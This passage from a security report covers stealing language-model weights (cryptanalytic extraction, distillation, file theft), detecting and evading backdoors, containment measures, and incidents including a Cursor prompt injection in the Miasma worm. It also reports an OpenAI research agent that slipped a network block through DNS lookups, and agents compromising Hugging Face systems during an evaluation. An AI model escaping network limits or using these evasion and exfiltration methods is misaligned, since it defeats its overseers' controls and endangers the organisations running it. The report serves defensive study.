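This matters more for organisations that run their own servers than for the large providers, most of which have removed logit bias. Chen and Gong recovered logits for all 128 test inputs through each of three widely used serving programs, vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp. An operator serving a privately trained model with one of these programs should check whether outsiders can set a logit bias. In Chen and Gong's tests, subtracting the largest logit from all the others before adding the bias removed the rounding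 leak, though an attacker could still recover the differences between logits.

### Isolating one component at a time

The rank method can't reach the second-to-last layer because it works only on a plain matrix multiplication, and the rest of the model is not linear. Recovering more weights requires a different approach, which researchers call cryptanalytic extraction because it resembles recovering a cipher's secret key by feeding the cipher chosen inputs.

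The approach began with simple networks built from ReLU neurons, which output zero until their input becomes positive. Suppose one neuron computes max(0, 2x₁ + 3x₂ − 6), and the network multiplies the result by 5. As an attacker increases the inputs, the output doesn't change until 2x₁ + 3x₂ reaches 6. After that, each unit of x₁ adds 10 to the output and each unit of x₂ adds 15. The attacker can infer from these slopes that the neuron's weights are in the ratio 2 to 3, and from the point where the slope changes that the constant is −6 on the same scale. Once the attacker has found every neuron in the first layer, they can calculate that layer's output and attack the second layer in the same way.

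Errors build up during extraction, and deeper networks can be much harder to extract. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) found that an earlier attack that sees only a classifier's final labels needs exponentially more queries as it moves to deeper layers. Their *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) reports the first complete labels-only extraction of trained deep networks of this kind. The copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of test inputs, but the networks had only four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each.

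In 2024, Carlini and colleagues listed several reasons these methods didn't apply to language models. The neurons in language models mostly use smooth functions instead of ReLU, so there is no sudden change of slope to find. Attention mixes information between tokens, and normalisation rescales the activations at every layer. In 2026, researchers found ways around many of these obstacles, at least when they could query the relevant part of the model directly.

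Attention turned out to be surprisingly easy in its simplest form. An attention head gives each token a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and returns a weighted average. Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, begin with inputs of one token. Its weight must be 1, so the answer shows what that token contributes regardless of the scores. They then send two tokens together. If one gives 10 alone, the other gives 0 alone, and the pair gives 7.5, the first token's weight must be 0.75. The difference between the two scores is then:

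log(0.75 / 0.25) ≈ 1.10

Each such difference is a linear equation in the unknown weights, so about d² queries are enough to solve for all the weights in a head of width d. With d = 4,096, that would be about 17 million queries for one head. Fewer are enough if the head's score matrix has low rank, as is common in practice.

Real models have many heads in each layer, and Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that queries can't always identify the weights of several heads uniquely, because different weights can produce exactly the same answers. Any set of weights that gives the same answers would be enough for someone stealing the model. Two other groups recovered standardised versions of multi-head attention later in 2026.

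Researchers have also recovered weights from feed-forward blocks. Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026) extended the older ReLU methods to smooth functions such as GELU and SiLU, which are close to straight lines outside a narrow region. Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, used the curvature of the functions instead of looking for kinks. With 8,193 queries to one block of a trained image model, they recovered the directions of its neurons' input weights with an average cosine similarity above 0.91. They then fitted the remaining weights and put the copied block into the original model, which gave the same classification as before more than 92% of the time. Rounding the outputs or adding noise protected the block only until the attacker took larger steps between queries.

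This result is more realistic than most because the target was a trained model. But Hasan and Vassilev had to feed numbers directly into the block and read its raw output, which no ordinary chat interface allows.

### One complete block

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, is a stack of blocks that each contain attention and a feed-forward network. Zheng, Chen and Dong (December 2026) recovered one whole block in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, including its normalisation and the connections that carry activations past each part. The attacker sees only the block's final output, where the effects of attention and the feed-forward network are already mixed.

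They separate the two by choosing inputs that make attention predictable. First, they send sequences that repeat one token a varying number of times and end in a token of zeros. The zeros make all the attention scores equal, so the answers reveal the combined effect of all the heads. Next, they send single-token inputs to isolate the feed-forward network, because a lone token always receives all the attention weight. They can then work backwards from the block's output to the attention output and separate the heads. To do this, they send each sequence together with its negative, which leaves the attention weights unchanged but reverses what attention adds. Finally, they adjust all the recovered weights together until the copy matches the recorded answers as closely as possible.

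All 72 test runs succeeded. The largest block had 1,049,088 weights and took 268,088 queries at most of the precisions tested, or 0.26 queries per weight. An older design with 788,224 weights took 0.47 queries per weight. The copies' outputs differed from the originals' by at most 0.82%, even when the original ran in bfloat16.

Less than one query per weight sounds remarkably efficient, but each answer was a list of 256 numbers:

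268,088 × 256 / 1,049,088 ≈ 65

The attacker therefore received about 65 numbers for every weight recovered. An interface that returns one token at a time gives away far less.

Zheng and colleagues also describe concurrent work from November 2026 by Xiaoen Lin and others, who extracted transformers with several layers. Their method separates the layers by scaling the inputs up or down, and it handles rotary positional encodings, a common way of encoding each token's position in the text. It requires the final activations at every position, and they tested it only on small models with synthetic weights. The target also ran in 128-bit arithmetic, far more precise than anything a commercial service would use.

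The table compares the conditions in the single-block attack with an ordinary closed service.

| | Zheng and colleagues | A closed model's interface |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the design | Every dimension known | Mostly secret, though an attacker may be able to estimate the width |
| Inputs | Any list of real numbers within a size limit | Tokens from a fixed vocabulary |
| Outputs | The full output vector for the last token | A token, and sometimes its probability |
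| Size | One block | Many blocks, each changing the input to the next |
| Weights | Drawn at random | Trained |
| Positional encoding | None | Usually present |

The restriction to tokens may be the hardest to overcome. Extraction works by making tiny changes to an input and measuring the effect, but tokens are discrete, so an attacker can't change one by a tiny amount. An attacker also can't choose what the twentieth block receives, because the first nineteen have already transformed the input.

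Scale is another barrier. At the rates Zheng and colleagues measured, a model with 8 billion weights would need:

8,000,000,000 × 0.26 ≈ 2.1 billion queries

8,000,000,000 × 0.47 ≈ 3.8 billion queries

At 100 queries a second, that would take between eight and fourteen months. This is only an illustration, because there is no evidence that the number of queries per weight would stay the same. That number fell from more than 5 in the smallest single block to 0.26 in the largest, so a wider block might need even fewer per weight. But an attack on dozens of stacked blocks could require far more queries or fail entirely.

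Some secure inference services expose the information these attacks need. Secure inference uses cryptography to hide the customer's text from the provider and the model's weights from the customer. The nonlinear steps are slow to compute this way, so some designs reveal intermediate activations to the customer in shuffled order, on the assumption that the shuffling hides the weights. In *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) realigned the shuffled activations and recovered close approximations of the weights of two small trained language models, Pythia 70M and GPT-2, for about $1 in queries. A provider considering such a service for a private model should therefore ask which intermediate values the customer receives.

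### Copying behaviour instead of weights

A competitor who wants what a model can do has no need for its exact weights. In distillation, the competitor collects the model's answers and trains another model, the student, to give similar ones. For each answer y to a prompt x, training lowers:

loss = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x and the tokens before yₜ)

Here q is the probability the student assigns to each token the original model wrote. This is ordinary fine-tuning, so it needs only the original model's text, and the student can have a completely different design.

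Some theoretical work examines how well a model could be copied if its interface returned logits rather than only text. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) extends the argument about rank from a single token to whole sequences. A follow-up, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), shows how an attacker who can query logits could use this structure to closely imitate a model's output distribution without recovering its weights. Commercial interfaces don't return those logits, so for now the practical attacks rely on text.

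The 2024 paper on the last-layer attack suggested that distilling a model would generally cost as much as training a new one, a view that is now out of date. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax. The same month, Google described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make its Gemini models reveal their reasoning.

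These claims come from the accusers and don't establish how much the resulting models improved. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts average fewer than 700 per account, which could pass for heavy but ordinary use. The total is also less than a hundredth of the 2 to 4 billion queries in the illustration above, and a normal interface would accept every exchange.

Providers often hide a model's full reasoning and show only a summary, partly to make distillation harder. An attacker can partly get around this by training another model to write plausible reasoning from the summary and the answer, then training the student model on that reasoning.

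Distillation aims for what Carlini and colleagues call accuracy, meaning that the copy does well on some set of tasks, rather than fidelity, meaning that it behaves like the original on every input. The student may therefore lack knowledge that the collected answers didn't cover, and it may refuse different requests than the original does. Its owner can read and steer its activations freely, but the student is a different network, so an attack developed on it still has to transfer to the original. A student trained on the target's own answers might be a better stand-in than the small open models that Hofer and colleagues used against GPT-5.

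### Stealing the file

Stealing the checkpoint file avoids all these difficulties. The thief gets every layer exactly as the provider trained it and needs no knowledge of cryptanalysis. At two bytes per weight, an 8-billion-weight model is a 16-gigabyte file, which takes about two minutes to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. A trillion-weight model would take about four and a half hours.

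The difficulty is reaching the weights file or the copy in a serving machine's memory. An employee might already have access. An outsider might break into the storage or the server, or copy the weights from a shared workstation GPU, as GPUBreach did.

Legitimate recipients can also leak a model's weights. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its first Llama models, and within about a week someone posted them publicly. A company that sends a private model to a hosting firm or a customer's own servers takes the same risk, because the model's security then depends on everyone who holds a copy.

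The table compares what each method gives an attacker.

| Method | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gets | Help with white-box attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial extraction | Logit bias, or a very large number of probabilities | The width, and sometimes the last layer | Very little |
| Cryptanalytic extraction | Direct numerical inputs and outputs | So far, single blocks and small models | Full, if it worked on a whole model |
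| Distillation | Many answers and the means to train a student | A model with similar abilities | Full on the student, but only indirect on the original |
| Stealing the file | Access to storage, a serving machine or someone else's copy | The exact weights | Full |

If an organisation has privately fine-tuned an open-weight model, a thief may need only the LoRA adapter, which works with the public base model and is even quicker to copy than a full checkpoint.

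Stealing a closed model's weights can harm its customers indirectly, by making the model easier to attack. The thief can calculate the model's refusal direction and search for adversarial strings on the exact model that customers use. The strings then don't have to transfer from a different model, and the provider would see none of the failed attempts in its logs.

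## Checking a model for tampering and limiting the damage

An organisation that wants to run a downloaded model can check where the file came from, compare it with the original, scan its weights and test its behaviour, in that order. The source check comes first because it takes minutes and settles some cases. A customer of a closed model can't see the weights, so they can use only the behavioural tests and the containment measures at the end of this section.

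### Signatures, hashes and a declared base model

The first check is to compare the download's hash, a type of checksum, with the one the original developer published. If they match, nobody has edited the file since its release. The published hash must come from somewhere the attacker doesn't control, because someone who can replace a file on a hub can often replace the hash displayed beside it.

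Digital signatures solve that problem. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. *Lazare, veni foras* recommends a signed manifest that also records the model's origins, its relationship to earlier versions and any later fine-tuning. It names two existing schemes, AIBOM and C2PA. C2PA began as a standard for authenticating media.

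A valid signature shows who signed the file and that it hasn't changed since, but not that the model is safe. An insider could edit the weights before they are signed, or a developer could unknowingly train on poisoned data and sign the result. A check at download also misses later changes to the stored file, so the operator should repeat it whenever the serving software loads the model. Even that won't detect changes made in memory after loading.

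A matching hash is still the best check for an unmodified copy of a well-known release. The check should cover every file in the download, including the chat template. The operator should also configure its software to load that exact version instead of the newest one, so an intruder who takes over the publisher's account can't send it a replacement.

A fine-tuned, merged or quantized copy can't match the original's hash. The copy's publisher can at least declare its base model and any changes, which makes the next check possible. An organisation that only wants a smaller version could avoid the problem by downloading the official release and quantizing it itself.

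### Comparing the weights with the base model

Subtracting the base model's weights from the suspect's shows exactly what changed. Fine-tuning and quantization change weights broadly, whereas a Lazarus backdoor changes a few lists of weights by a lot. Suppose an attacker replaces a neuron's gate weights g with a new list g′ that has the same overall size but points in an unrelated direction. The size of the change is:

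‖g′ − g‖ = √(‖g‖² + ‖g′‖²) = √2 ‖g‖ ≈ 1.41 ‖g‖

If fine-tuning had moved the gate weights of all the other neurons by about 2%, the edited neurons would have changed 70 times as much.

This comparison won't find a backdoor planted by fine-tuning. The JFrog trojan's adapter altered all the model's layers, as a harmless adapter might. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for subtler evidence in the same weight changes. If a model has learned to respond to a particular token, the changes to the early layers that process tokens should affect that token unusually strongly. The method therefore scores every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the weight changes act on it.

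The raw scores are nearly useless, because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever the training data. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes of one base model produced rankings with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar corrects for this by fine-tuning the base model several times on clean data and converting each token's score s into:

z = (s − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that token's scores in the clean models. The auditor does not have to run the suspect model. On two models with about 360 million weights each, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors.

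Khilar then evaded the test with two attacks. One left the layers the test examines untrained and filled them with random noise of a plausible size. The other added the test's score to the training loss as a penalty. Both attacks evaded the test every time, with the backdoor still working in every case. The penalty didn't reduce the model's normal accuracy, so an attacker who knows about the test has no reason not to evade it.

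The test also can't repair a model. Restoring all the weights it examined to their original values left the attack success rate at 97%.

Larger models may be harder to check. Khilar cites a detector that perfectly separated poisoned adapters from clean ones on a 1.5-billion-weight model but scored 0.65 on a 7-billion-weight model, where guessing would score 0.5. TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors, likewise concluded that weight analysis works best on smaller models with a reference set and "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

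### Scanning without a reference

Sometimes the publisher doesn't name a base model, or the operator has no reason to trust it. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that needs only the suspect model's files. It works in three steps:

1. Give the model nothing but the marker that opens a user's turn, and let it continue under 510 different sampling settings. Models tend to memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor, so some of the output may contain the trigger.
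2. Search the output for strings that keep recurring.
3. Put pieces of those strings in front of ordinary prompts and measure how the model reacts.

A trigger affects the model in three measurable ways. The tokens of the ordinary prompt pay little attention to the trigger's tokens, the output differs sharply from the normal output, and it becomes more predictable. The scanner measures predictability by entropy:

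H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

If 100 next tokens are equally likely, H is about 4.6. If a trigger raises one token's probability to 99% and leaves 1% for a single alternative, H falls to about 0.06.

The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of it often activates the backdoor. In a model with 270 million weights, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time.

AI News (2026) reported that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to give one fixed response, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of another six models, which had learned to write insecure code that varies from one answer to the next. It also warns that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that nearly match its trigger, which would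 make the trigger harder to find. Microsoft tested models of up to 14 billion weights and hasn't tried the scanner on models that take images.

The first step assumes that the model learned its backdoor from examples. Lazarus rewrites only a handful of neurons, so there may be no memorised examples to extract. Topic-based triggers are also a problem. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to Harry Potter, and it wouldn't have activated the backdoor. This wasn't a full test of Microsoft's scanner, since it used one sampling setting instead of the scanner's 510. But AISLE's code repairer also has a topic-based trigger, Linux kernel code.

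Another scanner, BAIT, searches for the planted response instead of the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer to various harmless prompts. If the token begins a planted response, the model tends to complete that response whatever the prompt was. Searching for a trigger doesn't help if a poisoned model misbehaves all the time, like the one Katie Paxton-Fear trained to write flawed code.

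For directly edited weights, *Lazare, veni foras* describes a detector that an AI agent helped to design. It examines the neurons in the last feed-forward block, each of which has gate weights g, a second input list u and output weights d. One of its five measurements is:

log ‖g‖ + log ‖u‖ + log ‖d‖

A neuron whose total is far from the others' is suspicious. Another measurement is whether a neuron's output weights point towards one token, as they must for the neuron to write that token. A simple statistical model combines the five measurements into a probability that somebody has edited the checkpoint. Microsoft's researchers fitted it on 151 checkpoints and tested it on 66 others.

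They also asked two commercial AI agents to audit checkpoints directly. Each audit started from scratch, with one checkpoint, no clean copy and a two-hour limit. Dabholkar and colleagues ran a similar audit of the image models that their own agents had backdoored, but let the auditor only read the weights, not run the model.

| Method | Tampered models in the test | Caught | Clean models in the test | Wrongly flagged |
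|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 41 with a fixed response | 36 (88%) | 13 | 0 |
| Lazarus detector | 35 | 32 (91.4%) | 31 | 3 (9.7%) |
| GPT-6 Astra auditing for Lazarus edits | 114 | 83 (73%) | 103 | 1 (1%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 auditing for Lazarus edits | 114 | 64 (56%) | 103 | 2 (2%) |
| Audit by Dabholkar and colleagues | 7 | 7 | Not stated | 0 |

The false-alarm figures are uncertain because the clean sets are small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 13 (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055). For the Lazarus detector, three false alarms in 31 are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 26%.

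Of the two commercial auditors, GPT-6 Astra gave no verdict on 102 of the 103 clean checkpoints, so it could flag tampering but never cleared a model. Opus 5.5 cleared 96 clean checkpoints but also 47 of the edited ones.

The Lazarus tests used edited checkpoints from only three base models and one editing method. The detector examines only the last feed-forward block, but in Dabholkar and colleagues' study, the agents that backdoored one of the image moderators concentrated their edits in the first layers of its language model. Those agents were not instructed to hide their edits from an auditor. The edits left outliers in a few layers while the neighbouring layers looked smooth, which a more careful attacker would try to avoid.

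Quantizing a model doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. When Dabholkar and colleagues tried it, one edited moderator kept its backdoor intact at both 4-bit and 8-bit precision. In most other cases the backdoor stopped working, but the model also started giving wrong or malformed answers to ordinary inputs. The unedited models still worked at both precisions, so if quantizing breaks a checkpoint but not its base model, the checkpoint is worth inspecting for tampering.

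### What a flag is worth

About half the models in these tests were tampered with. The same is true of a language-model test in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which used 12 models from the programme and 110 that the testers fine-tuned themselves. The share is presumably far lower on a public hub, so a flag there would be much more likely to be a false alarm.

Suppose a hub scans 10,000 checkpoints, of which 100 contain a Lazarus edit. At the measured rates, the detector would flag:

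100 × 0.914 ≈ 91 edited checkpoints

9,900 × 0.097 ≈ 960 clean checkpoints

91 / (91 + 960) ≈ 0.087

Roughly one flag in eleven would be right. If only one of the 10,000 checkpoints were edited, the detector would probably catch it but would also flag about 970 clean ones, so only about one flag in a thousand would be right. Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, reported that Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique outside the laboratory, so even one in 10,000 may be too high an estimate for this edit.

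A second check would help remove false alarms. If the hub sent all 1,051 flagged checkpoints from the first example to GPT-6 Astra, and Astra's mistakes were independent of the detector's, Astra would correctly flag about 66 of the 91 edited ones and wrongly flag about 9 of the 960 clean ones. Nearly nine in ten of the remaining flags would be right. But Astra's false-alarm rate is estimated from a single mistake. Both methods also examine the same weights, so they may well be wrong about the same models. At up to two hours each, the audits could take about 2,100 hours of running time.

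The calculation looks better for an organisation choosing one model. If it can easily use another copy or the official release, it loses very little by rejecting a clean checkpoint, so a false-alarm rate of 10% is tolerable. A clean result would also lower the chance that the checkpoint has been edited, from 1% to about 0.1% in the first example, though only for the kind of edit that the detector can find.

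### Testing the model as it will run

A behavioural test can reveal a backdoor only if it activates the trigger. One conversation in which the model can use a command line would be enough to reveal the JFrog trojan, if the tester recorded the commands and network lookups as well as the answers.

A test can miss a trojan if it differs even slightly from the real deployment. Haryati and Zychlinski tried their trojan with a tool-call format that wasn't in its training data. Two of six opening messages activated it on both tries, and the other four never did. A tester who used one of those four would have passed the model. Haryati and Zychlinski made a similar mistake during development. They passed a version that worked with only one type of prompt, because they had tested it with only that type.

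They recommend varying the tools, the stage of the conversation and the wording of the system prompt. The tester should also use the organisation's real kind of work, since some backdoors react to a subject or a company's name. Setting the clock forward checks for triggers that depend on the date. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors that are triggered by fine-tuning, so an organisation that fine-tunes a downloaded model should repeat the tests afterwards. It also cites triggers made of several short strings spread over a conversation, which single-question tests would miss.

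The number of tests needed to find a backdoor depends on how often its trigger appears. If the trigger occurs in one task in a thousand, the chance that n randomly chosen tasks all miss it is 0.999ⁿ. Bringing that below 5% takes about 3,000 tasks. An automated test can feasibly run that many, and it would catch most backdoors that ordinary work activates, but not one triggered by a secret phrase that only the attacker knows.

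### Backdoors that nobody can detect

In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can plant some backdoors that no efficient test of the weights can find. According to Khilar's summary, the proof covers two simple kinds of two-layer network and depends on two standard assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard. In essence, the assumptions are that nobody can efficiently tell certain lists of random numbers from lists that contain a hidden pattern. The attacker chooses numbers with the pattern, uses them as weights, and keeps the pattern as a key.

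Later work extended undetectable backdoors to pretrained image models. For one class of deep networks, undetectability does not depend on computational hardness assumptions, so even an auditor with unlimited computing power could not find the backdoor.

None of the constructions that Khilar lists involves a language model, and all of them assume an attacker who builds the weights directly. But Khilar credits Kaneko with an argument that an auditor could, in principle, detect backdoors planted by poisoning training data. A model can acquire a backdoor from examples only if training can learn the rule that recognises the trigger, and an auditor with the weights could reconstruct any rule that training can learn. Existing scanners still miss backdoors of this kind.

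The argument doesn't cover Lazarus or the edits by Dabholkar and colleagues, because in those attacks the attacker writes weights directly. Such edits have left visible traces so far, but nothing guarantees that future ones will, so a clean scan doesn't prove that a model is free of tampering. The theorems don't weaken provenance checks, because a matching hash still shows that nobody has altered a trusted release, however well an alteration might have been hidden.

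### Limiting what a bad model can do

Containment limits the damage from a backdoor even if nobody has found it, and also from prompt injection and honest mistakes. The simplest measure is to give an agent fewer permissions. Taking away the command line would disable the JFrog trojan. This wouldn't affect an agent that only answers questions about documents, but a coding agent needs the command line to install packages and run its own tests.

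Secrets are easier to remove from an agent's environment than tools are. Haryati and Zychlinski advise against storing passwords and keys there, where their trojan looks for them. A separate service can issue a short-lived credential when a task needs one. That takes some engineering and adds a point of failure, but the agent can still do its job. A compromised model could misuse the credential until it expires, so the credential should grant as little access as possible.

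Requiring a person's approval stops an agent from acting alone, but the time spent on reviews grows with the number of requests. If an agent runs 200 commands a day and each takes 30 seconds to review, someone spends 100 minutes a day approving commands and will probably stop reading them carefully. The JFrog trojan's command resembles the routine checks that agents run constantly, so a hurried reviewer might well approve it. It makes more sense to require approval only for actions with serious consequences, such as deleting files, changing a production system or sending data outside the organisation.

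Software can help choose which actions a person reviews. Haryati and Zychlinski report that a monitor inspecting each tool call caught every tested instance of the backdoored agent that waits for a chosen year, with a false-positive rate of 1.73%. If that rate held for an agent making 1,000 calls a day, someone would have to review about 17 harmless calls daily.

A monitor could also read the model's activations. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites detectors that recognised when backdoored test models were about to misbehave, without knowing the trigger. They scored above 99%, where guessing would score 50%. These detectors might not work on a different family of models, or on a backdoor that an attacker had trained to avoid them.

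Restricting outbound traffic makes stolen data harder to send, but the restriction has to cover name lookups, which the JFrog trojan uses. Haryati and Zychlinski therefore tested a name server that answers only for approved domains. The server refused every lookup the altered model made to send out the secret, and nothing left the network. Approved names still worked. The server also logged the refused lookups, including the encoded secret, so an alert could have detected them.

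An agent can use this route without a backdoor. Haryati and Zychlinski describe an OpenAI research agent, with no malicious training, whose internet access was blocked during a training task. The agent found that name lookups still got through and used them to consult an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused tool use in training, testing and operation for its most capable models until it had blocked the route at two separate layers and restricted lookups to approved names.

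A list of approved domains causes little inconvenience for an agent that uses the same few services every day. It seriously hinders a research agent that has to browse unfamiliar websites, because someone must approve each new domain. The list may also include domains that an attacker can use. The dated agent uploads stolen credentials to Amazon's storage service, which many companies would have approved for their own use. Cutting off the network completely would stop both attacks, but it would leave most agents of little use.

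Planting dummy secrets barely reduces usefulness. The operator puts a fake password or key where a thief would look and sets an alarm for any attempt to use it. False alarms should be rare because nobody has a legitimate reason to use the fake. The alarm works however the secret got out. The operator can also search the name server's log for encoded copies of the dummy, which could reveal the theft before anyone tries to log in.

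A dummy secret only detects a theft, and any real secrets stored beside it may have been stolen too. Its name also matters. The JFrog trojan reads one named variable, so a dummy under a different name wouldn't have caught it. The operator should give dummies the names that real secrets usually have and keep the real ones elsewhere.

These measures help much less when the model's output is itself the harm. A sandbox won't stop a backdoored moderation model from approving a marked image, or a code-repair model from adding a flaw that a programmer then accepts. The best protection is an independent check on the output, such as a second moderation model from an unrelated developer or a proper code review. A second model roughly doubles the computation and will reject some acceptable images that the first would have passed, while code review takes up some of the time the model was supposed to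 save.

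## How often model-layer and application-layer attacks happen

Every safeguard takes resources, so an organisation has to decide which attacks are worth guarding against, and that depends partly on how often they happen. Nobody has a reliable count. Companies disclose only some breaches, researchers scan the parts of the internet they can reach, and security teams attack their own products to test them. With all of these methods, it is easier to find a malicious sentence on a web page than a backdoor made to look like ordinary weights.

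In publicly reported incidents, attackers routinely steal credentials and poison software packages, and they have started planting prompt injections. But none of the break-ins described below relied on harmful behaviour hidden in a model's weights.

### Miasma and the settings of coding tools

Miasma is a worm, a program that copies itself from victim to victim. It spread among software developers in June 2026 through their AI coding tools, but did not change the models those tools use.

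*AI Security Incident Case*, an analysis by the security company NSFOCUS, describes three waves of attacks in five days. On 1 June the attackers poisoned 32 packages published under the name of the software company Red Hat, so that installing one ran malicious code. They had hijacked the publisher's release process, so the packages carried valid signatures. Two days later they poisoned another 57 packages with code that ran during a stage of installation that most security tools don't inspect. In the last wave they put malicious files directly into source-code repositories on GitHub, including one of Microsoft's, rather than into packages.

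Opening an infected project was then enough to start the malware. The attackers had added settings files for four tools. In Claude Code and Gemini CLI, the settings ran a script at the start of a session. In VS Code, the script ran when the developer opened the folder, with no AI involved. Only the Cursor file was a prompt injection. It instructed the model to run the script as part of setting up the project, so the script ran only if the model followed the instruction.

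Three of the four routes would therefore have worked even if the developer's model had resisted every prompt injection. Miasma is better evidence of insecure defaults in the software around models than of models' vulnerability to prompt injection.

The script collected keys for GitHub and cloud services and used them to infect more repositories. It sent the stolen data out through GitHub, which a software company can hardly block. NSFOCUS counted more than 473 affected package files at over 100 organisations. The worm reached Microsoft through an account that the attackers had used in May to poison one of the company's packages. Either nobody had replaced the account's credentials in the 17 days between the two attacks, or the attackers had stolen the new ones.

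GitHub's automated system disabled 73 Microsoft repositories within 105 seconds during the Miasma worm attack. News reports often say that all 73 were infected, but the number that contained the malware may be much smaller. According to Microsoft's statement in Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* (2026), the company removed some repositories while it investigated "potential malicious content" and restored all of them after review. Microsoft's researchers had published an analysis of the worm three days before it reached the company's code.

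### Stolen credentials and a hijacked AI tool

The thieves who took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 used one of Binance's own AI tools, but most of their other methods were familiar. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) recounts the company's incident report. In June, an engineer downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September, they offered another engineer a job at a fake company and persuaded him to download a coding test that contained malware.

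On 20 October they used his computer and the internal AI tool to take over the systems of two developers who worked on the exchange's wallets. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transfers.

Binance's list of the attackers' methods, quoted by Greig (2026) in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, includes "compromised internal AI tooling". Neither that article nor The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* describes any change to a model's weights, or any instruction planted in text that the tool read. The case is therefore not a known model-layer attack, and calling it a prompt injection would be a guess. It looks more like the misuse of an internal system that had too many permissions. A security expert in the Jerusalem Post article likewise treats the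 theft as a failure of workplace AI security, alongside the risk from fake interviews.

In some attacks the attacker uses the AI, and the target could be an organisation that doesn't use a language model at all. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) describes an AI agent that tried to steal Amazon cloud credentials from Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine. Perplexity blocked it, but related attacks obtained cloud credentials at two other companies.

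Anyone counting "AI incidents" has to check what each one involved. The AI Incident Database, a public register, lists the systems implicated in each case but depends on what people have published. Its entry for the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face contains 12 reports, so counting reports instead of incidents would make the best-publicised incidents look the most common. The register also can't include attacks that nobody has noticed or disclosed.

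### Malicious files on model hubs

An attacker who wanted to spread malicious weights would probably start with a model hub, but the best-documented malicious uploads there have been ordinary malware bundled with a model.

On 7 May 2026 somebody created a Hugging Face repository that copied the description of a genuine OpenAI release word for word. Hive Security reports that within 18 hours it was the site's top trending repository, with more than 244,000 downloads. The download included a short program that was supposed to load the model. Running it on a Windows computer silently fetched and started software that steals passwords and other data.

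Hugging Face removed the repository after a report from the security company HiddenLayer. CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026) explains that the harmful code was not in the repository, because the loading program fetched it from another server at the last moment. Hugging Face's scanners had trouble with this kind of attack for that reason. CipherWatch's full headline overstates the malware's reach by saying that it reached 244,000 users. Some people download a file several times or never run it, and the malware worked only on Windows. Nobody knows how many computers it infected.

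The upload is nevertheless the best evidence so far of how easily a stranger can get people to download a malicious model. A familiar name and a copied description were enough, and the same trick would presumably have worked for a backdoored model. An organisation that loaded only the weights, in a format that can't contain code, would have avoided this malware but not a backdoor in the weights.

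Private models can be exposed too. MITRE ATLAS, the non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a case study in which a researcher owned an organisation account on Hugging Face. According to the copy in Prompt Risk DB, a company's employees joined the account and uploaded private models, which the researcher could then read and change. The researcher added remote-control malware to one model and re-uploaded it.

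That malware was in a layer that can hold ordinary program code, so this attack also relied on code rather than learned behaviour. But the researcher had everything needed to steal the weights or plant a backdoor in them. The exercise shows that outsiders can sometimes get write access to a company's private checkpoints without breaking into anything.

An intruder in the hub's own systems could alter models that people already trust. When OpenAI's agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure during an evaluation in July 2026, the obvious worry was that they had changed some of the hosted weights. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications. The company was more definite about its own software packages, which it described as "verified clean". To verify the models as well, it would have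 to compare every stored file with a record that the intruder couldn't have changed.

### Prompt injections on the open web

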